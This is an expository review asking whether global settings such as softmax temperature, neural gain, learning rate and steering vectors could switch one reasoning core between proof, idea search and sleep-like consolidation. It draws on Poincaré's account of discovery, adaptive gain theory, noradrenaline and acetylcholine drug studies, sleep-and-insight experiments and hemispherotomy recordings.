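# Controllable cognitive states in artificial minds: arousal, exploration and learning-rate controls for proof, idea search and consolidation

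## Global controls, three modes of thinking, and the core they act on

A mathematician thinks in several different ways over a working day. In the morning she may hunt for an idea, trying odd combinations and dropping most of them. In the afternoon she checks a proof, where every line has to follow from the lines above it and a leap of imagination is a mistake. Then she goes to bed with the problem unfinished, and sometimes it looks different the next day. She knows roughly the same mathematics in the morning as in the afternoon, but she uses it differently.

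The question behind controllable cognitive states is whether an artificial reasoning system could change in the same way, and whether a few global settings would be enough to cause the change. These settings are how strongly the system amplifies signals, how random its choices are, and how fast it learns.

### Where the three modes come from

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described this pattern in his own work, in an essay reprinted at length in the Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Henri Poincaré*. For fifteen days he tried without success to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and by morning had established that they do exist. A later step, a link to non-Euclidean geometry, came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus during an excursion, and he verified it when he got home. Poincaré thought that he had been working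 unconsciously in between, and that the disorder of this work made unexpected combinations possible. It never gave him a long calculation ready made. Calculating and checking took "discipline, attention, will". He also noticed that he sometimes felt certain of an inspiration that turned out to be wrong, especially when it came to him half asleep in bed.

In 1926 the English social psychologist Graham Wallas turned this into four stages: preparation, incubation (leaving the problem alone), illumination and verification. Stokes (2007) traces the scheme largely to the introspective reports of the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. Wallas wrote that the stages constantly overlap, so that a person can be incubating one part of a problem while verifying another (quoted in The Marginalian's *The Art of Thought*, 2013). All of this is introspection by a few eminent men, so it is poor evidence about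 mechanisms, but it does describe what a mechanism would have to produce.

A mode is a lasting way of working. Two of the three modes, proof and idea search, come fairly directly from these accounts. Proof is the narrow mode, made of checked steps, and idea search is the wide one, made of varied proposals. The third mode, consolidation, comes from research on sleep and memory. It is the reworking of stored experience offline, while little new input arrives. It differs from Wallas's incubation, because Wallas thought the best way to incubate a problem was often to work on a different one, and a mind doing that is not offline.

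It is unclear whether sleeping on a problem helps. In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments*, Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) had people sort clouds of moving dots with two keys. At first, only the direction of motion indicated the correct key. Later, without announcement, the dots' colour indicated it too, which made the task much easier for anyone who noticed. Participants took a twenty-minute nap break and then continued. Among the 68 people in the analysis, those who had reached N2, a deeper stage than the first light doze (N1), were more likely to discover the colour rule. An earlier nap study by Lacaux and colleagues, using a number puzzle, had found close to the opposite: 83 per cent of those who reached only N1 found the hidden rule, against 30 per cent of those who stayed awake and 14 per cent of those who reached N2. The two tasks may draw on different mental processes,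 or one of the results may not replicate.

### The hypothesis

The core is the part of a system that holds its knowledge and skills, such as the learning circuits of a brain or the learned connection strengths of an artificial network. A control variable is a setting that changes how the whole core works but holds no knowledge of the task. The control layer is whatever sets these variables. The hypothesis is that one core can be a prover, a searcher or a consolidator, depending on how the control layer sets a few control variables.

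In the simplest version of the hypothesis, proof would need low randomness and little or no learning. Idea search would need high randomness and little learning, since most of the ideas will be bad and shouldn't be stored. Consolidation would need a higher learning rate during replay, when the system runs stored experience through itself again. This last case strains the hypothesis a little, because a learning rate only sets how much the system changes. Something else has to choose the material for replay and shut out the rest.

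The rival view is that the modes are mostly skills. People take years to learn to check a proof, and no control setting gives that ability to someone who hasn't learned it. If the modes are mostly skills, a setting can at best call up an ability that training has already put in the core. We need exact definitions of the controls before we can usefully ask how much of a given change of mode comes from the settings and how much from learned skill.

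### Temperature

Suppose a system has scored its options and has to pick one. A standard rule, the softmax, makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(value/T), where T is the temperature:

P(i) = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

The table gives the chance of picking each of three options, with values 2, 1 and 0, at three temperatures. It also gives two results calculated by multiplying these chances.

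| T | Picks value 2 | Picks value 1 | Picks value 0 | Picks value 2 ten times running | Picks value 0 at least once in ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 0.03% | 83% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1.7% | 61% |
| 4 | 42% | 33% | 25% | 0.02% | 95% |

In a ten-step proof where the sound move always has the top score and any other move ruins the argument, the cold system would finish five times in six, and the system at T = 1 about one time in sixty. If a good idea is the option the system rates lowest, ten tries at T = 4 will almost certainly find it, while the cold system would need thousands. Real proofs and ideas are messier than these examples, but no single temperature suits both jobs.

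The scores are the same in every row. Temperature never changes the order of the options, and adding 100 to all three scores would leave the table unchanged, because only the differences between them matter. The setting therefore carries no information about which option is good, which is what one wants from a control variable. A low temperature is also no substitute for checking, because if a false step has the highest score, lowering the temperature makes the system take that step more reliably. Poincaré's vivid but mistaken certainties were errors of this kind, and he caught them only when he tried to write out the proof.

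Designers of reinforcement learners (systems that learn from reward by trial and error) commonly start with a high temperature and lower it as learning proceeds. They call this annealing, after the slow cooling of metal. Aston-Jones and Cohen (2005), in *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function*, object that the modeller usually fixes the cooling schedule beforehand, so it can't respond when a source of reward runs out and the temperature should rise again. A control layer is needed to monitor how well the learner is doing and reset the temperature.

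Temperature is also only one way to produce exploration, which means trying options other than the one that currently looks best. OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a course text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, mentions a bonus reward for untried actions and deliberately optimistic starting values. Both steer the search towards what the system hasn't seen, while temperature only adds noise.

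### Learning rate

Let V be a stored estimate and r a new observation. The simplest learning rule moves V part of the way towards r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate V moves toward the observation r. With V = 10 and r = 20, the estimate moves to 11 if α = 0.1 and to 18 if α = 0.8. Which is better depends on whether the 20 was a fluke or reflects a real change. If it was a fluke and the next observation is 10 again, the slow learner's estimate falls to 10.9 and the fast learner's to 11.6. If the world has changed and every observation is now 20, the slow learner needs sixteen of them to reach 18, which the fast learner reached in one.

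The rule can be written as V ← (1 − α)V + αr, a running average in which old observations fade. At α = 0.1, about 73 per cent of the original estimate survives three updates; at α = 0.8, less than 1 per cent does. A higher α makes learning faster but memory less stable. OIST's rule of thumb is that averaging over about N past samples takes a learning rate of about 1/N. In a neural network, α likewise multiplies the correction that each training step makes to the network's many weights, or connection strengths. Plasticity is the general term for a system's capacity to change in this way.

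Unlike a badly chosen temperature, a badly chosen learning rate changes the core itself, and this difference matters for safety. A bad temperature setting produces bad choices only until someone resets it. Setting α back to zero stops further learning but does not undo the damage already done to the core.

### Gain, and why it can be temperature under another name

Gain is the factor by which a unit amplifies its input. A common model of a neuron or network unit with net input x and gain G is

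activity = 1 / (1 + exp(−Gx))

When the gain G rises from 1 to 4, activity rises from 0.62 to 0.88 for x = 0.5 and falls from 0.38 to 0.12 for x = −0.5. Raising the gain widens the contrast between excited and inhibited units, here from 0.24 to 0.76, and pushes each unit towards being either on or off. Aston-Jones and Cohen use this function to describe the effect of noradrenaline, a chemical that the brain's arousal system releases widely. Arousal here means the brain's level of activation.

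Now apply gain to the values in the softmax rule. Multiplying every value by G turns exp(v/T) into exp(Gv/T), which is what dividing the temperature by G would have done. Theorists usually write the inverse temperature, 1/T, as β, and with T held at 1 gain and β are the same number. The case of two options makes this plain. As Mikhael, Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, write it out, the softmax for two options reduces to

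P(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v₁ − v₂)))

This is the gain function again, with the difference in value as its input. If two options differ in value by half a point and β = 4, the better one has an 88 per cent chance of being chosen, the same 0.88 as above.

So a neuroscientist who writes about arousal and an engineer who writes about exploration may be describing the same control. *Computational Psychiatry of ADHD* (Hauser, Fiore and colleagues, 2016) uses this identity to propose that the variable responses typical of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder reflect low gain in neural circuits, which appears in choices as a high decision temperature. OIST's chapter recounts a broader proposal by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya, in which noradrenaline regulates β and other brain chemicals regulate other settings.

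The identity holds only when gain multiplies the values going into the choice and does nothing else. Gain applied elsewhere can have the reverse effect. For example, if a unit triggers a response whenever its activity passes 0.6, then at G = 1 a relevant signal of 0.5 gets through (0.62) and a distraction of 0.3 does not (0.57). At G = 4 both get through, the distraction at 0.77. This toy case resembles Aston-Jones and Cohen's argument that a lasting, uniform rise in gain across the brain is "tantamount to increasing noise" and favours exploration. A brief burst of gain just after a decision has formed does the opposite and locks the decision in. *Artificial Creativity*, a 2025 paper on machine creativity, also treats high gain as the broad, associative state and low gain as the focused one. Predicting whether high gain will make a system search more widely or less therefore requires knowing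 where and when the gain is applied.

Choices depend on β times the difference between two estimated values, and we can infer only the product from behaviour. A chemical that sharpened the estimates would therefore look just like one that lowered the temperature. Mikhael and colleagues argue that dopamine can affect both how precisely an animal stores a value and how much it later trusts the stored value. Storing the value belongs to the core, while trusting it is closer to a setting, so dopamine may act on both of the parts that the hypothesis separates.

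### Weights, context and steering vectors

A language model is a neural network that scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a program draws a token from them. Temperature acts at this last stage, after the network has computed the scores.

Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The context is the text the model works from, including its instructions, any documents and what it has written so far. A model can learn a new task from its context alone, which researchers call in-context learning. OIST also describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues on a much smaller network, which kept adapting to new reward probabilities after its weights were frozen because its internal activity tracked them. Setting the weights' learning rate to zero therefore doesn't stop all learning, but what the system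 learns this way lasts only as long as the context or activity that holds it.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. A thinking model is trained further to reason at length before it answers. This further training changes the weights, and the change could add new skill or act more like a switch for skill the base model already had.

A steering vector acts inside the network. At a given layer the model's activity is a long list of numbers, h. Researchers choose a direction v in the same space and add some amount a of it while the model runs:

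h′ = h + a·v

One common way to find v is to take the average activity over texts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over texts that don't. If v has length 1, the activity along v rises by exactly a and the activity at right angles to it doesn't change. Later layers then process the altered list, so even a change confined to v at one layer can have side effects in the output. Setting a to zero restores the original model.

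Gain multiplies existing activity, whereas steering adds to it. The number a is a good candidate for a control variable, but v may have thousands of entries, which can carry a lot of content. A direction that made a model more careful would look like a control, but one that supplied the key lemma of a proof would be adding knowledge. Researchers who study language models also use "arousal" to mean the intensity of the emotions a model represents. The algebra above does not connect that kind of arousal to temperature.

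### Four tests of separation

None of these fields has an agreed standard for when a control counts as separate from the core. The four questions below are a provisional test, which most real cases will pass to varying degrees.

One test for a control is whether someone can change it without altering the learned weights. Temperature and steering pass easily. The learning rate is harder to classify, because changing it doesn't immediately alter the weights, but its only purpose is to set how much training alters them. Extra training fails unless someone can show that a smaller intervention, with the weights left untouched, has the same effect.

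We can tell whether a control selects among skills or supplies them by removing it or holding it fixed, then checking whether the core keeps its abilities. Holding it fixed is often the fairer test, because removing a control can impair performance even when the skills are stored elsewhere. Aston-Jones and Cohen report that monkeys with very low activity in the brainstem source of noradrenaline are drowsy and do badly at tasks that need attention, but this doesn't imply that the brainstem stores the skills for those tasks.

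The softmax rule applies to anything that scores its options, but the same temperature can affect two cores differently. At T = 1, the core in the table picks its favourite option 67 per cent of the time. A core with the same preferences but values twice as large picks it 87 per cent of the time. A steering vector transfers even less well, because its entries refer to one network's internal coordinates, and there is no reason to expect a separately trained network to share them.

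The control should change only what it is meant to change. This is the hardest of the four tests to pass and the easiest to skip. A temperature high enough to give varied ideas also randomises the arithmetic in the same answer. Hauser and colleagues attribute erratic reaction times and errors of attention and inhibition, across many unrelated tasks, to one deficit in gain. In an artificial system, a setting that widened the search for ideas might also make the system follow its instructions less reliably, and grading the ideas would not reveal this. Testers therefore have to measure, in every mode, the behaviours the control is meant to leave unchanged, because a safety test run in the proof setting is weak evidence of how the same weights behave in the search setting.

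## The mammalian brain: arousal chemicals, sleep and disconnected cortex

Mammalian brains already do something close to what the hypothesis proposes. The same cortex supports an animal when it concentrates on a task, when it leaves the task to look for something better, and during sleep, when the brain reprocesses what the animal learned while awake. Part of the shift between these states comes from neuromodulators, chemicals that small groups of cells release over wide areas and that alter how other circuits respond and learn. Neuroscientists have linked noradrenaline to the balance between focus and exploration, and acetylcholine to the balance between taking in new memories and consolidating them. The evidence for acetylcholine is stronger.

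### Adaptive gain theory

All the noradrenaline in the cerebral cortex comes from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells on each side of the brainstem, with about 16,000 per side in humans. Its fibres reach nearly every region of the brain. In many places, noradrenaline strengthens a neuron's response to its other inputs, whether excitatory or inhibitory, and reduces its background firing. Aston-Jones and Cohen treat this as a rise in gain. Their adaptive gain theory describes the effects of brief and lasting rises and when each is useful.

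The theory grew out of recordings from monkeys. In one task a monkey had to release a lever when it saw a target, such as a vertical bar of light, and hold still when it saw a similar distractor. Targets appeared on a fifth of trials, and the animals were right more than 90 per cent of the time. When they were performing well, their locus coeruleus cells fired at a moderate, steady rate and added a short burst about 100 milliseconds after each target, some 200 milliseconds before the monkey released the lever. Distractors produced little or no burst. When the experimenters swapped target and distractor, the cells began to burst after the new target before the monkey's behaviour had fully adjusted.

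In another task, with two levers, the bursts were timed more closely to the monkey's response than to the picture on the screen. There was no burst when the monkey saw the picture and did nothing, or when it moved a lever for no reason between trials. This rules out both a simple reaction to the picture and a simple movement command. Aston-Jones and Cohen conclude that the outcome of a decision triggers the burst.

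Many layers of neurons lie between the circuit that decides and the muscles that act, and each can add noise and delay. If gain rises everywhere just as the circuit reaches its decision, the later layers all follow it at once. The burst that raises gain this way is called phasic firing. It has to come at the right time but carries no information about which lever to press, so it fits the definition of a control variable well.

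At other times the cells fired faster at baseline and the bursts shrank or disappeared. Aston-Jones and Cohen call this the tonic mode. The monkeys then made more false alarms, were worse at telling targets from distractors, and more often failed to fix their eyes on the centre of the screen, which they had to do to start a trial. Performance plotted against baseline firing forms an inverted U. Animals are drowsy at the low end and distractible at the high end, and they perform best in the middle, where the bursts are large. This curve resembles the Yerkes-Dodson curve, an old psychological finding that people and animals do most tasks best at moderate arousal.

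The two modes are probably the ends of one continuum. Usher and colleagues simulated 250 locus coeruleus cells and switched them between modes by changing the strength of their electrical coupling. In a later model, changing the baseline drive to the cells had the same effect. So changing a single continuous quantity could be enough to shift the whole system.

Aston-Jones and Cohen propose that the tonic mode, which makes the brain worse at its current task, serves exploration. Two frontal areas that track rewards and drawbacks, the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex, send strong projections to the locus coeruleus. In their account, when a task has been unrewarding for long enough, these areas push the locus coeruleus into the tonic mode, and the animal disengages from the task and tries other things. The frontal areas would then be a control layer, but they fit the hypothesis awkwardly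 because they are themselves cortex and learn from experience like the rest of the core.

The lever tasks could not establish this because they offered nothing better to find, so a searching monkey and an inattentive one would have looked the same. Recordings also don't show what causes what. Aston-Jones and Cohen had some preliminary causal evidence. A drug that lowered baseline firing steadied one unusually distractible monkey, and a drug that raised it made other monkeys worse. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (Warren, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) describes stronger animal experiments since then. Tervo and colleagues had rodents play against computer opponents that tried to predict their choices. The animals exploited patterns in weak opponents' play but gave up on patterns and responded at random when the opponents were strong. Raising noradrenaline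 release in the anterior cingulate encouraged the random behaviour, and suppressing the release discouraged it. Kane and colleagues raised tonic firing directly in animals doing a foraging task, and the animals disengaged from what they were doing.

Researchers often use pupil size as a stand-in for noradrenaline in people. Jepma and Nieuwenhuis found larger pupils before exploratory choices in a gambling task. But in the preregistered experiments in *Explore or reset?* (2019), pupils widened briefly when people chose to stop mental work for leisure and also widened when they chose to go back to work, so the widening seems to signal switching more than exploring.

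### Two kinds of uncertainty

Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, give a statistical account of the same chemicals. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that a learner in a changing world has to track. Someone who checks the weather forecast every day knows roughly how often it is wrong. Yu and Dayan call this expected uncertainty and assign it to acetylcholine. If the forecasts suddenly become much worse, perhaps because El Niño has set in, the old estimate no longer applies. They call this unexpected uncertainty and assign it to noradrenaline. A rise in either one should make the brain rely less on its expectations and more on its senses, and learn faster about the new conditions.

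They illustrate this with a task in which several coloured arrows appear before a light comes on at the left or right. One colour predicts the side of the light, though not perfectly, and the others are irrelevant. From time to time, without warning, the experimenter changes which colour matters and how reliable it is. When the trusted arrow points the wrong way, the learner has to decide whether that was bad luck or a change of rule. Yu and Dayan's model assumes a change of rule when

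NE > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

where ACh is the estimated chance that the arrow is wrong and NE is the current doubt that it is still the arrow to follow. If the arrow is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 0.02, and one failure can be enough to make the learner start over. If it is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the threshold is 0.375, and the learner puts up with several failures.

Halving noradrenaline made the model detect one rule change late and miss the next. Halving acetylcholine made it mistake unlucky outcomes for a rule change and become distractible. Halving both did less damage than halving either alone. Sara and colleagues had found something similar in animals: a drug that lowers noradrenaline relieved the learning and memory deficits caused by damage to the acetylcholine system. Anyone tuning such a system would have to set the two levels together.

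Yu and Dayan see their account as close to the idea that tonic noradrenaline promotes exploration, since a learner who has just found that the rules have changed has good reason to explore. Unlike a pure control variable, however, the acetylcholine level in their model is itself knowledge of the task, namely that the current arrow fails 30 per cent of the time. This knowledge is limited, and the model leaves the rest, such as which colour to follow, to working memory in the prefrontal cortex. Still, the clean division between control and core becomes one between what the system believes and how far it trusts those beliefs.

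Some evidence fits Yu and Dayan's account. Rats given a drug that raises noradrenaline adapted faster when the useful cues in a maze changed from spatial to visual. Marshall and colleagues (2016) gave people drugs acting on noradrenaline, acetylcholine and dopamine during a reaction-time task. In their abstract, quoted in Neuroscience News' *Three Brain Chemicals Affect How We Handle Uncertainty*, they link noradrenaline to learning about unexpected changes and acetylcholine to telling chance fluctuations from changes of context. Yu and Dayan had proposed a similar division, and Dayan co-authored both papers.

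Yu and Dayan concede that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is blurred, because an animal that has lived through enough changes comes to expect them. They also note that individual acetylcholine cells can project to quite specific areas of cortex, so a single global level is a simplification. It is a simplification for serotonin too. In *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations*, Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki (2021) conclude from recent work in mice that serotonin's effects differ from one target area to the next.

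### What the drugs do to people

Cook, Swart and colleagues (2019), in *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, tested how methylphenidate (the drug in Ritalin) affects the learning rate. Methylphenidate blocks the reuptake of both noradrenaline and dopamine. In a double-blind design, 102 people took 20 mg of it on one day and a placebo on another. On each trial they chose between a blue and a green box to win points. The odds stayed the same for 50 to 60 trials in stable phases and changed every 10 to 30 trials in volatile phases. A good learner should have a higher learning rate in the volatile phases.

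On placebo, the participants' average learning rate was 0.33 in both volatile and stable phases. On methylphenidate, it was 0.35 in volatile phases and 0.30 in stable ones. Inverse temperature, β, did not change significantly (3.4 on the drug, 3.1 on placebo), and accuracy was 69 per cent on both days. This is fairly good evidence that a drug can shift the learning rate while leaving the randomness of choice roughly unchanged.

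The volatile rate barely changed, and most of the difference came from slower learning in the stable phases, which was itself only a trend. The simplest theory, that more noradrenaline means faster learning, predicts that both rates would rise. The slower learning was an improvement, because everyone was learning faster than the best rates for this task, which were about 0.16 and 0.21. Methylphenidate seems to have acted less on the learning rate than on whatever adjusts it. It also helped only with what people learned from their own wins and losses. It had no significant effect on how they learned to use advice of varying quality, which was shown as a red frame around one box. A global learning-rate control would have affected both kinds of learning.

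The results on exploration are harder to reconcile. Warren and colleagues gave 22 people both a placebo and 40 mg of atomoxetine, a week apart. Atomoxetine blocks noradrenaline reuptake. The participants played short games with two options that gave different numbers of points. After four forced choices, they had 1, 6 or 11 free ones. Exploring is worthwhile with six choices left but not with one, so the researchers measured how much noisier the first free choice became as the number of remaining choices grew. They expressed this noise as a temperature, measured in points.

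When people had seen one option three times and the other once, the noise in their choices on placebo rose from 5.2 with one choice left to 9.8 with six. On atomoxetine it rose only from 6.2 to 7.6. If we ignore any bonus for the less familiar option, people on placebo would pick an option worth ten points more 87 per cent of the time with one choice left and 74 per cent with six. On atomoxetine they would do so 83 and 79 per cent of the time. Extra noradrenaline reduced random exploration, although the researchers had expected an increase based on adaptive gain theory. Directed exploration, the deliberate choice of the less familiar option, did not change. An earlier experiment by Jepma and colleagues with reboxetine, another noradrenaline reuptake blocker, found no effect on exploration.

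Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, blocked noradrenaline instead. They split 60 people into three groups and gave one group 40 mg of propranolol, which blocks one family of noradrenaline receptors, another a dopamine blocker and the third a placebo. Participants chose among three apple trees, one of which was sometimes plainly bad. Picking the bad tree suggests that, with some small probability ε, a person ignores everything known about the trees and chooses any of them with equal chance. This is a cruder randomness than a moderate temperature, which mostly leads to options that are nearly as good as the best. People on propranolol picked the bad tree less often and made the same choice more consistently when a trial was repeated. Their ε was about 0.7 standard deviations lower than in the placebo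 group. The dopamine blocker had no such effect, and neither drug changed how often people tried a tree they had never seen.

That result supports the idea that noradrenaline makes choices more random, but *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* (2022) reports another propranolol experiment in which blocking noradrenaline, if anything, made choices more random. So far, raising noradrenaline has reduced randomness or had no effect, and blocking it has reduced randomness once and apparently increased it once.

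An inverted U can explain all of this. If choices are noisy at both very low and very high levels of noradrenaline, a drug's effect depends on the person's starting level. Warren and colleagues suggest that their participants, three hours into a long session, were tired and below the optimum, so atomoxetine raised them to it. But without a measure of each person's starting level, the curve can explain any result. Warren and colleagues also suggest that atomoxetine may have strengthened the phasic bursts more than the tonic level, which would make choices less noisy, and a recording study by Bari and Aston-Jones supports that. A pill cannot target just one of the two modes of firing, and on adaptive gain theory they have opposite effects.

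These experiments are small, and none refutes the theory. *Research progress on the role of the locus coeruleus in cognitive function*, a 2026 review, still links high tonic firing to exploration. But nobody can yet say with confidence whether raising or lowering noradrenaline would make a given person search more widely.

### Two stores for memory

Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, can wipe out recent memories and leave old ones intact. New memories must therefore depend on the hippocampus only for a while. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, asked why a brain would be built like that.

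They found an answer in an artificial network that had learned facts about plants and animals, including that birds fly and fish swim. They then taught it about penguins, which are birds that swim and don't fly. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned quickly but damaged what it knew about other birds and fish, because the same connections stored all of these facts. When they mixed penguins in with continued practice on the other animals, it learned about penguins more slowly but kept its earlier knowledge.

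Complementary learning systems theory holds that the brain uses two stores with different learning rates. The hippocampus learns an event from a single exposure and keeps it separate from other events. The cortex changes only a little each time, which lets it pick up what many experiences have in common. Later, the hippocampus repeatedly reinstates the event in the cortex, mixed in with other memories, and the cortex gradually absorbs it. At a learning rate of 0.01, for example, it takes about 230 repetitions to move an estimate nine tenths of the way to a new value.

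A control layer therefore need not raise the core's learning rate for consolidation, although the rate rises in the simple version of the hypothesis. The cortex can learn slowly all the time, while the source of its input changes offline. No setting of a single learning rate would achieve consolidation without a second, faster store.

### Acetylcholine as a switch

Sleep begins with N1, a light doze. In N2, the cortex shows short bursts of faster rhythm called spindles. In N3, or slow-wave sleep, cortical neurons fall silent together about once a second. REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements and the most vivid dreams, usually follows, and the cycle repeats through the night. Each stage has its own chemistry. The noradrenaline row below follows Aston-Jones and Cohen, and the serotonin row follows sensor recordings that Doya and colleagues describe.

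| | Waking | Slow-wave sleep | REM sleep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noradrenaline | High | Low | Almost none |
| Serotonin | High, with bursts and dips | Low, rhythmic | Almost none |
| Acetylcholine | High | At its lowest | High |

Something like replay happens in slow-wave sleep. Wilson and McNaughton (1994), in *Reactivation of Hippocampal Ensemble Memories During Sleep*, recorded hippocampal cells in rats and found that cells that had fired together while the animal explored tended to fire together again in the sleep that followed.

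The neuroscientist Michael Hasselmo proposed that acetylcholine controls which way information flows between the hippocampus and the cortex. While the animal is awake, high acetylcholine weakens the connections that run back from the hippocampus to the cortex, so new input dominates and old memories don't get mixed into it. In slow-wave sleep, acetylcholine drops, these connections recover, and the hippocampus can drive the cortex. His proposal is at least compatible with several experiments cited by Yu and Dayan, in which acetylcholine suppressed feedback and signals within the cortex while sparing or even boosting input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals.

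If Hasselmo is right, keeping acetylcholine high during slow-wave sleep should block consolidation. Gais and Born (2004) tested this in *Low Acetylcholine during Slow-Wave Sleep Is Critical for Declarative Memory Consolidation*. Participants learned word pairs, a task that depends on the hippocampus, and practised tracing a figure seen in a mirror, which does not. The researchers infused physostigmine, which stops the body from breaking down acetylcholine, during the part of the night richest in slow-wave sleep. The drug completely removed the usual benefit of sleep for the word pairs. Mirror tracing improved as normal, and the drug had no effect on consolidation when people stayed awake, with their acetylcholine already high.

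Two years later, Rasch, Born and Gais (2006) ran the opposite test in *Combined Blockade of Cholinergic Receptors Shifts the Brain from Stimulus Encoding to Memory Consolidation*. They blocked acetylcholine receptors in people who were awake, starting half an hour after learning. Compared with people on placebo, the participants remembered the earlier material better but were worse at learning new material.

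Raising acetylcholine impaired consolidation and reducing its action improved it, a pattern the noradrenaline experiments failed to produce. This also looks like a real switch between modes, because new learning got worse when consolidation improved. But neither experiment observed the hippocampus training the cortex. Both measured recall of word lists, which acetylcholine could affect by another route. Mirror tracing was unharmed, which shows that acetylcholine levels govern one kind of memory rather than all learning in the brain.

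### Does a sleepy brain find better ideas?

Kekulé is supposed to have seen the ring structure of benzene in a vision of whirling snakes, and Mendeleev to have dreamt the periodic table. *Dreaming and insight*, a 2013 review, notes that such stories are difficult to validate. Researchers studying sleep and insight have mostly used the number reduction task instead. In each trial, according to *Differential Associations of Early- and Late-Night Sleep with Functional Brain States*, participants apply two simple rules to turn a string of digits into seven responses, the last of which is the solution. Nobody tells them that the last three responses always mirror the three before, so the second response is already the solution. Anyone who notices this can stop after two responses.

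Wagner and colleagues trained people on this task, then had them spend eight hours asleep, awake at night or awake during the day. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) puts the base rate of discovery at about 20 per cent and reports that a night of sleep tripled it.

*Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (Lacaux et al., 2021), the nap study that favoured N1, used the same task with a twenty-minute break. The researchers expected that result because creative thinking seems to need both spontaneous association and enough control to judge what comes up, and people in N1 may still have some of each. The advantage over staying awake was very large. But the N1 group had only 24 people, and the low rate for deeper sleep is based on 14 people, two of whom found the rule. The researchers also couldn't assign people to sleep stages, and those who doze off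 lightly in a laboratory may differ in other ways from those who stay awake or sleep more deeply.

The preregistered study by Löwe and colleagues, the closest to a replication, has the same self-selection problem. About 86 per cent of those who reached N2 discovered the colour rule, compared with 64 per cent of those who reached only N1 and 56 per cent of those who stayed awake. The overall slope of the brain's electrical spectrum, meaning how steeply power falls from slow rhythms to fast ones, predicted insight beyond what sleep stage predicted. The slope might be a better measure than the stages, which divide a continuous process into steps, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs a separate test.

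Sleep may not be necessary. Lacaux and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten minutes of quiet rest in a dim room more than doubled the number of people who found a hidden rule, compared with ten minutes of activity. The experimenters didn't check for sleep, though, so some of the resters may have slipped into N1.

Each of these tasks has one hidden regularity, which participants have already seen many times before the break. They could find it through consolidation, which extracts what experiences have in common, without searching widely through varied proposals. None of these studies shows that a sleepy person produces more ideas or stranger ones.

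Cueing during sleep gives better evidence of cause and effect, because the experimenter decides at random which puzzles to cue. Sanders and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving*, paired puzzles with sounds in the evening and played the sounds of half the unsolved ones overnight. The next morning people solved 32 per cent of the cued puzzles and 21 per cent of the others. Konkoly and colleagues (2026), in *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, tried to influence what people dreamed about. Their 20 participants, many of them experienced lucid dreamers, later solved 42 per cent of the puzzles that had appeared in their dreams and 17 per cent of those that hadn't. That comparison is weaker than it looks, since people may dream about the puzzles that interest them most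 or that they have nearly solved. Also, a sound tied to one puzzle directs the brain to that particular problem, which makes it closer to an instruction than to a control variable.

### Cortex without its arousal input

Drugs adjust the settings slightly, but surgery for severe epilepsy sometimes removes them altogether. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons cut all the connections between a diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, and the rest of the brain, but leave the tissue in place with its blood supply. The patient lives on with the other hemisphere. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded the electrical activity of the brain in ten children who had this surgery. They recorded the children while awake, before the operation and between seven months and almost three years after it. Seven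 had an entire hemisphere disconnected, and three had only the rear part of one disconnected.

After surgery the isolated cortex produced large slow waves, although the child was awake. The slope of its spectrum, the same kind of measure that Löwe and colleagues used, fell between the values for N2 and N3 sleep in a comparison group of 44 healthy children. The hemisphere that stayed connected to regions below the cortex looked awake, even though it too had lost its links to the other hemisphere. Colombo and colleagues therefore conclude that the slow waves come mainly from losing input from below the cortex. Work on split-brain patients supports this conclusion. Surgeons had cut the links between their hemispheres but left the lower connections intact, and *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* reports that this was not enough to let one hemisphere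 sleep while the other was awake.

Slow waves also appear in slices of cortex in a dish and in slabs of cortex isolated in living animals, so they seem to be what cortical circuits produce when left alone. If so, the cortex depends on a supply from outside to maintain wakefulness, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

But the isolated cortex differed from a normally sleeping one. It had no spindles, which need the thalamus, and its slow waves were smaller and longer. Without input, the cortex was in a cruder state than the consolidation mode, and Colombo and colleagues don't know whether these waves contribute to learning or are just idle activity.

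The operation cuts the fibres from the locus coeruleus and the acetylcholine cells, but it also disconnects the cortex from the thalamus, the senses and the other hemisphere, so nobody can say how much of the change comes from the missing arousal chemicals. The tissue was also diseased before surgery, and its spectrum already looked more like N1 sleep than full wakefulness.

Whether the disconnected cortex is conscious is also an open question. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, inferred a reduced level of consciousness from brain imaging. A later and larger imaging study raised the possibility of an "island of awareness". Colombo and colleagues think their recordings favour absent or reduced awareness, but they warn against inferring this from slow waves alone, because some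 people with strong slow waves are conscious.

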